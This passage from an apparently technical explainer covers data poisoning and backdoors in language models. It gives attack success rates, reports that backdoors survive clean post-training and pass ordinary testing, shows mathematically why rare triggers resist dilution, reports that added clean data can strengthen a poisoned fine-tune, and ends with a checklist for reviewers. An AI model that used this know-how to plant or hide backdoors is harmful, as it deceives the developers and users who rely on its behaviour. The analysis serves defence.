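| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The results depend heavily on how successes are counted. Counting the prompts with at least one success suits an attacker who gets many attempts, but the last column is more relevant to someone worried about a single response. The results also varied between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts with a success ranged from 24% to 84%.

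Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. With ordinary text and the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Ordinary testing did not reveal it either. The poisoned models issued the command in 0.0% of responses to standard clean prompts, and before post-training they averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this figure comes from one training run.

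### Why the experiments do not contradict the theorems

Attacks that add a fixed number of bad points to an average weaken as clean data are added. In 100 dimensions, 250 bad points that pass a length check can move the average of 10,000 points by about 0.25, but the average of a million points by 0.0025. The attacks on language models did not weaken in this way.

The difference is that a backdoor concerns a group of inputs that clean data hardly cover. Suppose a share $p$ of clean documents contains the trigger and the attacker adds $k$ more to $n$ clean ones. Among the documents with the trigger, the corrupted share is

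$$\frac{k}{k+pn}.$$

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, $p$ is zero and this share is 100%, however large $n$ is. The attacker then only needs enough documents for the model to learn the rule, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this number barely depends on the dataset's size.

A learner can meet a bound on average distance and still have such a backdoor, as the mail filter showed. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* proves that a learner can keep its average error to at most $\eta+\epsilon$. Even if a language model met this bound with $\eta = 0.00016\%$ and $\epsilon = 0$, it could fail on every request containing the trigger if only one request in a million contained it. The theorem also requires classifiers of finite VC dimension and a subroutine that finds the best-fitting one, so it doesn't apply to the way developers train language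 models.

Differential privacy and partition ensembles limit the effect of changing a given number of training examples, which suits this threat better than a limit based on the fraction changed. But using differential privacy to keep 250 documents from more than doubling the probability of any output would require $\varepsilon \le \ln 2/250 \approx 0.003$, about a thousandth of the values used for private language models.

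Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, describe poisoned examples that do little on their own but create a backdoor once someone adds similar clean examples without the trigger. In one experiment from the full paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 600 poisoned examples were meant to make a model adopt a persona when a certain name appeared. With up to 1,000 clean examples, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000, it appeared 72% of the time for one model and 77% for another, although the poisoned share of the data had fallen to 2.9%.

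Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, and training tends to link the planted behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task contain the task without the behaviour, so training on them links the behaviour to the trigger instead. General instruction data, which don't resemble the poisoned examples, had almost no such effect.

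This is consistent with bounds that grow with $\eta$. Such a bound limits the damage from the worst attack at each poisoned share, and a particular set of bad examples may do far less damage than that at one share and come closer to it at another. Even so, inspecting each data source separately, or measuring only the poisoned share, can miss a dangerous combination. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison depends on model size and how far training has progressed, so a share that was harmless in one training run may be harmful in another.

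### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who has to judge a claimed guarantee can ask the following questions.

1. What does the bound compare the output with? If it limits only the shift, ask for separate evidence of accuracy on clean data.
2. Is the distance an average over inputs? If so, divide $r$ by the share of inputs that matter most. If the result is 1 or more, the bound gives those inputs no protection.
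3. May the adversary see all the data and the algorithm before choosing what to change, and can it delete and replace points as well as add them?
4. Does the bound hold for all attacks at once, or only for each attack planned in advance?
5. Who could have changed the data, and how many records could they reach? Recalculate the bound for three times the assumed number.
6. What evidence from outside the received data supports the assumptions about the clean data? Ask which genuine groups are small enough for the defence to delete.
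7. What is $r$ for the actual $n$, $d$ and $\eta$, with all constants included? If the paper gives only an order of magnitude, it has not given a usable number.
8. Is the algorithm in the proof the one that will run, with the same settings? Check whether anyone tuned it on clean data that a real defender would not have.
9. What happens when a premise fails? An algorithm that refuses to answer is safer than one that returns a wrong answer without warning, provided that somebody has planned for refusals.
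10. If there are experiments, did the attackers design their attacks against this particular defence, and how did they count success? Compare their best result with the proven bound to see how much remains unknown.
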